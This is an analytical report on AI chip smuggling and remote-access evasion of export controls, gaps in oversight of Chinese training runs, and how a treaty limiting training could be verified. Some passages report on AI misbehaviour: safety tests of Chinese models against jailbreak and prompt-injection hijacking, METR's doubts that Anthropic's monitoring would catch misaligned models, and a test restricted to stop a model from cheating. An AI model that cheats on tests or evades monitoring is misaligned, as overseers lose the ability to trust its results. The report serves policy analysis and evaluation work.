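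China did not welcome the American proposal to slow down either. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He still concludes that Washington should threaten tighter restrictions to obtain a mutual deal.

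### Whether evasion itself has made anyone hurry

Evasion was not the stated reason for any of these decisions to hurry or to weaken a safety commitment. Altman and Trump were reacting to a Chinese model whose chips are still in dispute. Anthropic's February explanation was about competitors.

The closest link between evasion and racing is a prediction Anthropic made in *2028*, published in May 2026. Anthropic argues that smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation have kept Chinese laboratories close behind American ones. It warns that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and that governments might hesitate to regulate. Anthropic gives no example of an American company bringing a release forward for this reason, and it had been urging a crackdown on smuggling since 2025.

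The timing is evidence against the idea that news of evasion makes leaders speed up. Prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, and in June Feith told senators that recent reports suggested vast quantities of advanced American AI technology had been getting past the controls. The companies began their slowdowns two months later.

When officials did respond to evasion, they tightened the controls, but slowly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says that the Commerce Department reportedly stalled for months over blacklisting Megaspeed, then added it and six other south-east Asian entities to its list on 23 November, days after the new rule on remote access took effect. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, combined with an end to H200 licences, would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 to 12. It does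 not estimate the effect of smuggling alone.

Evasion could still have had an effect not visible in these decisions. A company that thinks a rival is close behind may slow down for six weeks when it would otherwise have slowed down for six months, and outsiders would see only the six weeks. Amodei's rule implies this kind of loss, but his company's delay was so much shorter than its lead over China that evasion probably did not determine how long the delay lasted.

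## What evasion does to oversight of who trains what

The amount of training that evasion hides from overseers depends on what they could see without it. No government is known to have a complete list of the world's large training runs. Regulators and analysts rely on developers' reports, export paperwork, cloud companies' customer files, filings with Chinese authorities, and whatever developers publish.

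### Laws that apply above a compute threshold

Regulators would ideally base their rules on what a model can do, but as Belfield points out, governments often learn of a dangerous ability only after the developer has trained or even released the model. A developer can calculate the number of operations in a training run beforehand, so lawmakers use that number as a rough proxy for the model's abilities.

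The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and send summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally to the state.

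A developer that gathered enough diverted chips could reach both thresholds. The times below assume a single site that achieves 40 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold of the November 2026 export rule | 760 | 1 year | 10 years |
| Hao Global's chips that probably reached China | 1,776 | 5 months | 4.5 years |
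| Servers that prosecutors say Supermicro's co-founder and others diverted in spring 2025 | 29,000 | 10 days | 100 days |

Neither law depends on where the chips are or who sold them. The EU's duties apply to a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe, even as a free download, but not to one that keeps the model for its own use in China. California would find it hard to enforce its law against a company with no business in the state, and its stricter duties don't apply to many Chinese developers because their revenue is too low. Z.ai, a leading Beijing developer, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI).

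Both laws also rely on the developer to count its own operations honestly, and hidden chips make that count harder to check. A company known to have 3,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, which is below the European threshold. With another 10,000 diverted chips, it could reach about four times the threshold in that time, but an outsider who knew only about the first 3,000 would have no reason to doubt a claim that it had stayed below.

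The US federal government no longer requires reports of training runs. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the American approach after the September accord as self-regulation. In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mounted* reports that it had not released the text.

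### Export licences and cloud customers

The Commerce Department learns from an export licence who is buying the chips, how many, and for what declared purpose. Officials can visit the site to confirm that the chips are there, though in China they need the commerce ministry's cooperation. For the H200, the department also wants the Chinese buyer to screen its customers. These conditions concern who uses the chips and whether they use them for military purposes, but do not require the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to tell Washington what it trains.

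A cloud company knows more, including who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. The number of chips and the length of use set an upper limit on the size of a training run. For example, the 15,000 B200s that Tencent rented from a Japanese provider could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven weeks. Billing records usually don't show whether the customer is training a model or running one, and they contain nothing about safety tests.

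These records remain mostly private. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It was still not in force when ChinaTalk counted China's compute in early 2026. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. The licensing rule of November 2026 gives exporters a strong reason to ask data centres about their Chinese customers, and licence applications will give the Commerce Department some of the answers. But the rule covers access to chips and creates no general duty to report training runs.

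Cutting off Chinese developers' access to rented clusters abroad may reduce what Washington could learn about them. A developer that loses access to a cluster in Malaysia may buy diverted chips or use Chinese ones, and then no foreign company has customer records on it. ChinaTalk argues that the government should collect cloud companies' records even if it does not block the customers.

### What Beijing can see

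Chinese authorities know more than American ones about the models that Chinese companies release, because companies usually have to file a security assessment before offering a model to the public. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and privacy violations. This requirement to file applies whether the model was trained on smuggled, rented or licensed chips.

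CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, which is consistent with this emphasis on domestic content.

The Chinese government also publishes some information about the country's total AI compute. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a March 2026 speech, posted by China's National Data Administration, that put the total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China. It is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips, and a national total does not show who has the chips.

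### Licensed chips are not under American safety oversight either

The information available to overseas governments and researchers is largely the same for all three kinds of chips.

| Source of information | Diverted chips in China | Rented chips in south-east Asia | Licensed chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | Only if the developer offers the model in the EU | The same | The same |
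| California's SB 53, above 10²⁶ operations | Hard to enforce without business in the state | The same | The same |
| Export licences and site visits | Hidden or false buyer | Data centre, and its Chinese customers if it needs a licence | Buyer, quantity and declared use |
| Cloud company's customer file | None abroad | Customer, number of chips and hours | None abroad |
| Filing with Chinese authorities | Only if the developer offers the model to the Chinese public | The same | The same |
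| Papers and downloadable weights | Whatever the developer publishes | The same | The same |

When chips are diverted, the United States mainly loses information about how much computing power a laboratory has, and much less safety supervision. Officials lose the export paperwork, and if the laboratory previously rented its chips, they also lose the cloud provider's customer file, but neither record contains safety tests. If a laboratory in Hangzhou replaced 10,000 smuggled chips with 10,000 licensed ones, American officials would know more about how large a model it could train, but they would have no more power to inspect the model or delay its release.

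That intelligence could still matter for safety, because a government that knows a rival's capacity can judge how soon to expect a dangerous model and whether an offer to limit training is honest. Under a future treaty, missing records would directly hinder inspectors. Smuggling would also weaken supervision more if Washington made safety tests a condition of chip licences, as Belfield's plan would in effect do, because developers could use smuggled chips to avoid the tests.

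### Tests of Chinese models after release

Foreign governments can test a Chinese model once its developer publishes the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded it, ran it on its own servers and finished assessing it on 8 July. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and probably the most capable downloadable model at the time. Z.ai had published results for coding but none for cyberattack abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email.

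CAISI's own results were mixed:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used prompts known to defeat safeguards.
- It refused none of ten tasks in which it had to write working attack code step by step without an openly malicious purpose.
- It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.
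- None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

The comparison with American models may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's own online service. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' additional filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 from its weights, without any filters that Z.ai may run on its servers. People who download the model also run it without those filters, so CAISI's results are relevant to them. They can also remove the model's refusals altogether, so good results on these tests are weak evidence of what a determined user could do.

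In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the assigned attacks. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and deliberately included a route for the attacker. In a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest models did so for about half the flaws.

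These results show that a leading Chinese developer can release a model with weak protection against misuse. Neither assessment identifies the chips that trained the model, so the results do not connect that weakness to evasion. They also do not cover models that a company does not release. Kimi K3's lower capability limited the damage it could do, and weak oversight will matter more as Chinese models improve.

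Releasing a model's weights helps oversight because governments and independent researchers can test the model and check the developer's claims without asking the developer. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI's tests put the gap at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But releasing weights also makes oversight harder, because nobody can recall them once people have copied them. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 a month after the release, so a serious discovery would have come too late to keep the model out of circulation. The British and American institutes reported on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, but they had no power to stop the release.

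### Safety frameworks and voluntary delays in China

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models and deciding which results should make it stop or add protections. Zhipu, as Z.ai was then called, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, none of them Chinese. The most detailed Chinese document is a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets warning levels and "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but commercial developers do not have to follow it.

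Some Chinese developers publish safety work. DeepSeek included safety tests in its 2025 paper on R1 and rated the model on its own as moderately safe. The model did better when DeepSeek added a separate system to screen questions and answers, but people who download the weights can leave that system out.

Z.ai also became more open about cyberattack abilities in the summer of 2026. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No American regulator could have ordered this delay. It gave defenders some time to prepare, but the company lost control of the model once it released the weights. Z.ai also published two cyber scores for GLM-5.3, having published none for GLM-5.2 in June. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes how the company restricted internet access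 in one of the tests to stop the model from cheating.

### How much outsiders learn about an American developer

How much is lost when evasion avoids oversight also depends on how well oversight works where it exists. Anthropic has accepted more outside review than most developers. Its August 2026 report on catastrophic risks is 186 pages long and covers some models the company had not released. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed two sections.

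Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

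METR had much more access for its next assessment, which looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

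Competition therefore reduced public oversight at Anthropic, which has no known need for smuggled chips. Evasion could reduce oversight further if it brought more rivals close enough to benefit from a leading company's methods, but Anthropic did not cite smuggling or China as its reason.

Access also let the outside reviewers consider models before their release, and let Jurkovic and colleagues find weaknesses that readers of the public report could not have found. No comparable outside review of a Chinese developer's internal models is publicly known. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside frontier companies, had four participants, all American. Licensing every chip in China would not give outsiders this kind of access to Chinese developers' models.

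### Whether illegal chips make developers more secretive

A developer with illegal chips has good reasons to hide its hardware, because disclosing it accurately could expose its suppliers to prosecution and lead the Commerce Department to blacklist the developer.

The evidence that evasion makes developers more secretive is mostly circumstantial. DeepSeek published precise chip numbers and hours for V3, which it said it trained on lawful H800s. The later report about smuggled chips is unconfirmed, so the two cases cannot show whether illegal chips made the company more secretive. American developers with lawful chips also withhold such details. In 2023, OpenAI declined to disclose the hardware or compute used to train GPT-4, citing competition and safety. A Chinese developer that stops publishing these details may have the same motives.

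A company that is secretive about its hardware can still be open about safety. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its export blacklist in January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it chips that some of its Chinese competitors can buy more easily. Z.ai therefore has more reason than most to say little about its hardware, although no public evidence shows that it used diverted chips. It still published the weights of its best models, and by August 2026 it had published more about their cyberattack abilities than it had in June.

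Researchers would get better evidence by comparing what each developer published before and after it acquired illegal chips, and then comparing any change with the growing secrecy of American companies. They cannot do this until a court case or a leak establishes which developers had such chips and when.

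## Can a breach be detected in time: engineering studies and earlier treaties

An agreement to limit AI training would need inspectors with far more access than any regulator has today. They would have to count the chips each country declares, find chips it has not declared, and check what the declared chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a country intending to cheat will exploit whichever of these tasks the inspectors do worst. Supervising declared data centres closely achieves little if the country can train its model in an undeclared one.

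### Counting declared chips

Counting AI chips needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which each country reports which data centres house AI chips and keeps a register of the chips and their owners. Inspectors would visit and compare a random sample of chips with the register, while cameras and guarded exits would stop chips from leaving between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments willing to admit foreign inspectors could have the register and visits working within a year, and the guarded exits within two.

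A count reveals the location and size of a country's data centres to the other side, but nothing about its models. Baker and colleagues consider this information much less sensitive than details of how the data centres are used, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Random samples keep the work manageable. If 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing, each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is there. The chance of noticing at least one missing chip in n checks is

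1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which reaches 95 per cent at about 300 checks, whether the country has declared 100,000 chips or 10 million.

Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of noticing that 0.1 per cent of the chips are missing, which is 2,000 chips in a declared stock of 2 million. With 300 checks, they would notice a gap of that size only about a quarter of the time.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose the sample themselves and can tell a working chip from a dummy. Given the replica servers alleged in the Supermicro case, inspectors would want to verify each chip's identity electronically.

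### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip can also show roughly where it is without an inspector visiting. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy.

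In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, published an early proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It concluded that the proposed method is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the institute estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The 2026 paper rates the software version as feasible in the near term, but says a version built into tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

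Nvidia has since built something similar. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately and planned to offer it as an optional update. According to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025), the software would show the country or region where a chip is running and would be available first for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

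Whether such checks should be compulsory is still in dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist, since it worries about losing the trust of customers abroad, and with it market share, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

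In September, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which is more cautious than the early proposals. It recommends timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects this method to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET also wants an independent body to run the servers, since a chip company would have a conflict of interest.

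One shortcoming is that someone with physical possession of a chip may be able to extract its secret key and use another device to answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests, which is encouraging but does not show that it could tell millions of chips apart or resist a government trying to defeat it.

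A treaty would have to work against states, which could keep chips for years and have their best engineers try to break their security, whereas smugglers want to resell chips quickly. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the keys in existing chips would withstand such an effort, and expected a location system for use between states to take two to four years.

A software update could add older chips to such a system, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests manufacturers could supply one. But the owner has to install it. A smuggled chip that never receives the update will not respond, and the lack of a response does not show where the chip is.

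### Chips missing from the declaration

Random checks cannot find a chip that its owner never declared, because inspectors draw their sample from the declaration. Suppose a country has a million chips but declares only 900,000, leaving out 100,000 that smugglers brought in before the treaty. If every declared chip is in its place, inspectors will find nothing wrong, whether they check 300 chips or all 900,000.

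Smuggling before a treaty therefore makes the starting count less reliable, and every later inspection depends on that count. Inspectors would normally check a declaration against manufacturers' sales records, but the records for a diverted chip lead to a buyer in another country who no longer has it. If every government and manufacturer cooperated, inspectors could add up all the chips ever sold, subtract those they had found or seen scrapped, and learn how many were missing, but not who had them. Without that cooperation, they would not know how many to look for, because Epoch AI's estimate for China has such a wide range.

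An honest government could also get its declaration wrong. Beijing may not know which companies hold smuggled chips, and the owners may fear that coming forward would expose their suppliers to prosecution in the United States. The resulting undercount would look like cheating by the state, even though it came from earlier smuggling. An amnesty might persuade some owners to declare their chips, if Washington were willing not to prosecute the people who sold them.

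Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. About 500 data centres worldwide can draw more than 10 megawatts, and a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors may have to account for clusters that are each quite small.

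Tracking from the factory works best for chips made after an agreement begins. The number of older undeclared chips does not fall until they wear out.

### What the declared chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a chip is must still determine whether it is training a forbidden model or running a model for customers. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheating country would have to defeat all six. The study covers activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, and draws on interviews with 18 experts.

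| Layer | What it could detect | How ready it is | What the inspected country reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Ideally only whether it complied |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Needs development, and new hardware for the strongest version | Samples of its data traffic |
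| Sensors for power and heat, with repeat runs | Computing missing from the declaration | Unsolved technical problems | Power use, and code and data for the repeat runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Nearly ready, reliability unclear | Answers to narrow questions |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Nearly ready, reliability unclear | Answers to agreed questions, and perhaps more |
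| National intelligence | Any breach, including at undeclared sites | Already in use, reliability unclear | Whatever the other side's spies can obtain |

The chip-based layer builds on a feature called Confidential Computing. A chip with this feature runs a program that both sides have approved, keeps the data encrypted, and signs the result. An inspector could learn that a model had passed a safety test without seeing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

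But the inspected country would own the chips and might have made them. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features from leading chip companies. Flaws in a finished chip often can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security alone and fit them to existing data centres. The sensor method works like an audit:

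1. The data centre declares every large job it has run.
2. Inspectors repeat random parts of those jobs on a cluster that both sides guard, to confirm that the jobs took place as described.
3. Sensors measure how much work the chips did in total.
4. If the total is larger than the declared jobs require, the remainder needs an explanation.

The result can only be as precise as the sensors. If they were accurate to within 5 per cent, a country with a million declared chips could use the equivalent of 50,000 of them for something else without raising an alarm.

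Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder restriction that doesn't require inspecting anyone's code. Inspectors would have chips wired into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could answer customers' text questions, but it couldn't exchange data quickly enough to join a large training run. Governments could do this with existing equipment, physical inspections and cameras. The restriction would also prevent some harmless work, such as generating video, and a change in training methods could make it ineffective.

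They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof box and monitor the chip. They estimate that it would take one to two years to develop and another to produce and install. They think physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. An agreement could therefore start sooner if countries accepted more intrusive inspections, but Coe and Vaynman found that states are most reluctant to allow inspections of this kind.

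The methods that depend on people are the closest to ready. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini model, so a secret project of similar size would need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that the chip-based and sensor-based layers could still be circumvented until much more research is done.

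### A draft agreement that relies on informants

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned many of these ideas into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, so their limits are strict. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also outlaw some AI research.

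The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would check the other with its own intelligence services. The international body would share everything it learned with both. The draft describes states' information gathering and individual informants as key sources. It protects whistleblowers from retaliation, gives them anonymous channels and offers their families asylum. It does not offer them payment, because governments might regard that as bribing their citizens.

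Scher and colleagues rely on informants partly because remote observation fails for small clusters. The times in this table assume 8-bit numbers and half of the chips' theoretical speed.

| Hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations | Usefulness of satellite images | Usefulness of whistleblowers and sales records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | High | High |
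| 10,000 | 1.2 days | High | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Limited | High |
| 100 | 4 months | None | High |
| 16 | 2 years | None | High |

The ratings are the drafters' judgements, not test results, and the rating for sales records looks optimistic for diverted chips. Scher and colleagues do treat the black market as a separate problem. They estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, and want intelligence services to watch smuggling networks and repair shops. Governments could also buy undeclared chips, or have them moved to a monitored building and let the owners keep using them remotely. They argue that new production will not make the old chips harmless, because the danger depends on the number of unsupervised chips, not their share of the total.

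A government that suspects a site can ask for a challenge inspection. The host country has to open the site within 24 hours, but doesn't have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Each inspection also needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. On the usual meaning of consensus, either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion but would not reveal what was inside the site.

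The draft also allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a project to build superintelligence. Its drafters see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, where they are easier to disable. This gives a country that fears its rival a reason to keep some chips off the list, even if it doesn't plan to train anything with them.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

Past export controls and treaties show how long a breach can last when the authorities depend on paperwork, informants or inspections of declared sites. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee, CoCom. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's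 rules banned the sale, so the companies told their governments that the equipment was simpler machinery.

The machines arrived between 1982 and 1984. In late 1985 a former employee of the Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The affair became public only in 1987, after the United States pressed both governments to investigate. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, Japan strengthened its export controls, and Congress imposed trade sanctions on the companies involved.

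By then the Soviet Union had been using the machines for years. Experts still disagree about how much they helped, because some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived. Investigators of chip smuggling have the same difficulty linking a shipment to a particular model. In the Soviet case, officials had approved the exports based on false descriptions in the paperwork, and they learned the truth from someone who had worked on the deal.

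### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the treaty took effect in 1975. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. Around the time it signed, the Soviet government began to greatly expand its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

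In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The United States suspected a breach of the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The decisive evidence came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never saw Russia's main military laboratories.

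The Soviet programme stayed secret for 14 years after the treaty took effect, although far more people worked on it than have worked on any AI model. An agreement that relies on informants may therefore not expose a breach in time. Soviet scientists had no safe way to report a breach, and their families could not easily leave with them. The draft's asylum and anonymous channels would improve on that, but only if people inside a closed state trusted them. Even a fatal accident did not settle whether there had been a breach, because the other parties had no right to inspect.

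### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared. During the 1980s, Iraq also built a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors visited, but in buildings they had no routine reason to enter. The inspections found nothing wrong because the declared material was where it should have been.

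Iraq hid the programme for about ten years. It came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to accept much more intrusive inspections. Inspectors, helped by foreign intelligence and a defector, found enrichment equipment that summer and captured documents about the weapons work in September.

The IAEA then began to collect dust and other samples that can reveal undeclared nuclear work, made more use of intelligence from member states, and reaffirmed its right to demand inspections of undeclared sites. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information in countries that accept it. Scher and colleagues use the protocol as a precedent for the inspections they propose.

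Iraq showed the mistake in the sampling example, because an accurate check of declared material could not reveal what was undeclared. An AI agreement could include from the start the stronger inspection powers that were added after Iraq. But inspectors would have no equivalent of the dust samples, because enrichment leaves particles that can be found years later, whereas a data centre that has finished a forbidden training run looks much like one that has not.

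### How fast a breach could matter

Someone reported the Toshiba sale about three years after the first delivery, a defector exposed the Soviet programme after 14 years, and Iraq's was uncovered after around ten. In Gan's example of a pause, the response window starts at only 12 months and keeps shrinking. If detection took as long as it did in these cases, a cheat would overtake its rival long before anyone found out.

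These three cases somewhat understate what inspectors could detect under an AI chip agreement. None of them combined continuous on-site monitoring, complete production records and a right to visit suspicious places. AI chips also come from far fewer facilities than germs or machine tools do, need a lot of electricity and become outdated within years. On the other hand, inspectors can seize uranium or destroy a laboratory, but finding the chips that trained an AI model does not undo the breach if the country has already copied the model file elsewhere.

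Scher and colleagues shortened the deadlines with this in mind. Their draft gives a government five days to explain a suspicious situation, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even so, 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could finish a banned run within the 36 hours allowed for acknowledging the complaint. One such run would not be a catastrophe in itself, because companies have already trained much larger models. Inspectors would have more time if a dangerous system required months of experiments and several large runs, as Gan's model in effect assumes.

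That time could shrink during an agreement, even if nobody smuggled another chip. As training methods improve, a stock of undeclared chips that was too small to worry about when the agreement was signed could become dangerous. This is Scher and colleagues' main reason for restricting research as well as chips. Research restrictions would be harder to enforce than limits on hardware, since a small team can develop a new algorithm with ordinary computers.

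AI could also affect how well inspectors can catch cheating. Scher and Thiergart note that security experts currently define the strongest attack as roughly 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A government with AI systems as good as human experts might put the equivalent of 100,000 people on an attack. Inspectors could use AI too, but they cannot quickly replace security hardware that turns out to be weak.

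Much of the work of counting chips could begin before any agreement exists. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start tracking domestic clusters larger than 1,000 H100-equivalents, watch the black market, and voluntarily tell each other about their largest data centres. Manufacturers could also preserve their sales records and chip identifiers. Fewer chips would then be unaccounted for when a treaty took effect, and inspectors could spend less of a short response window looking for them.
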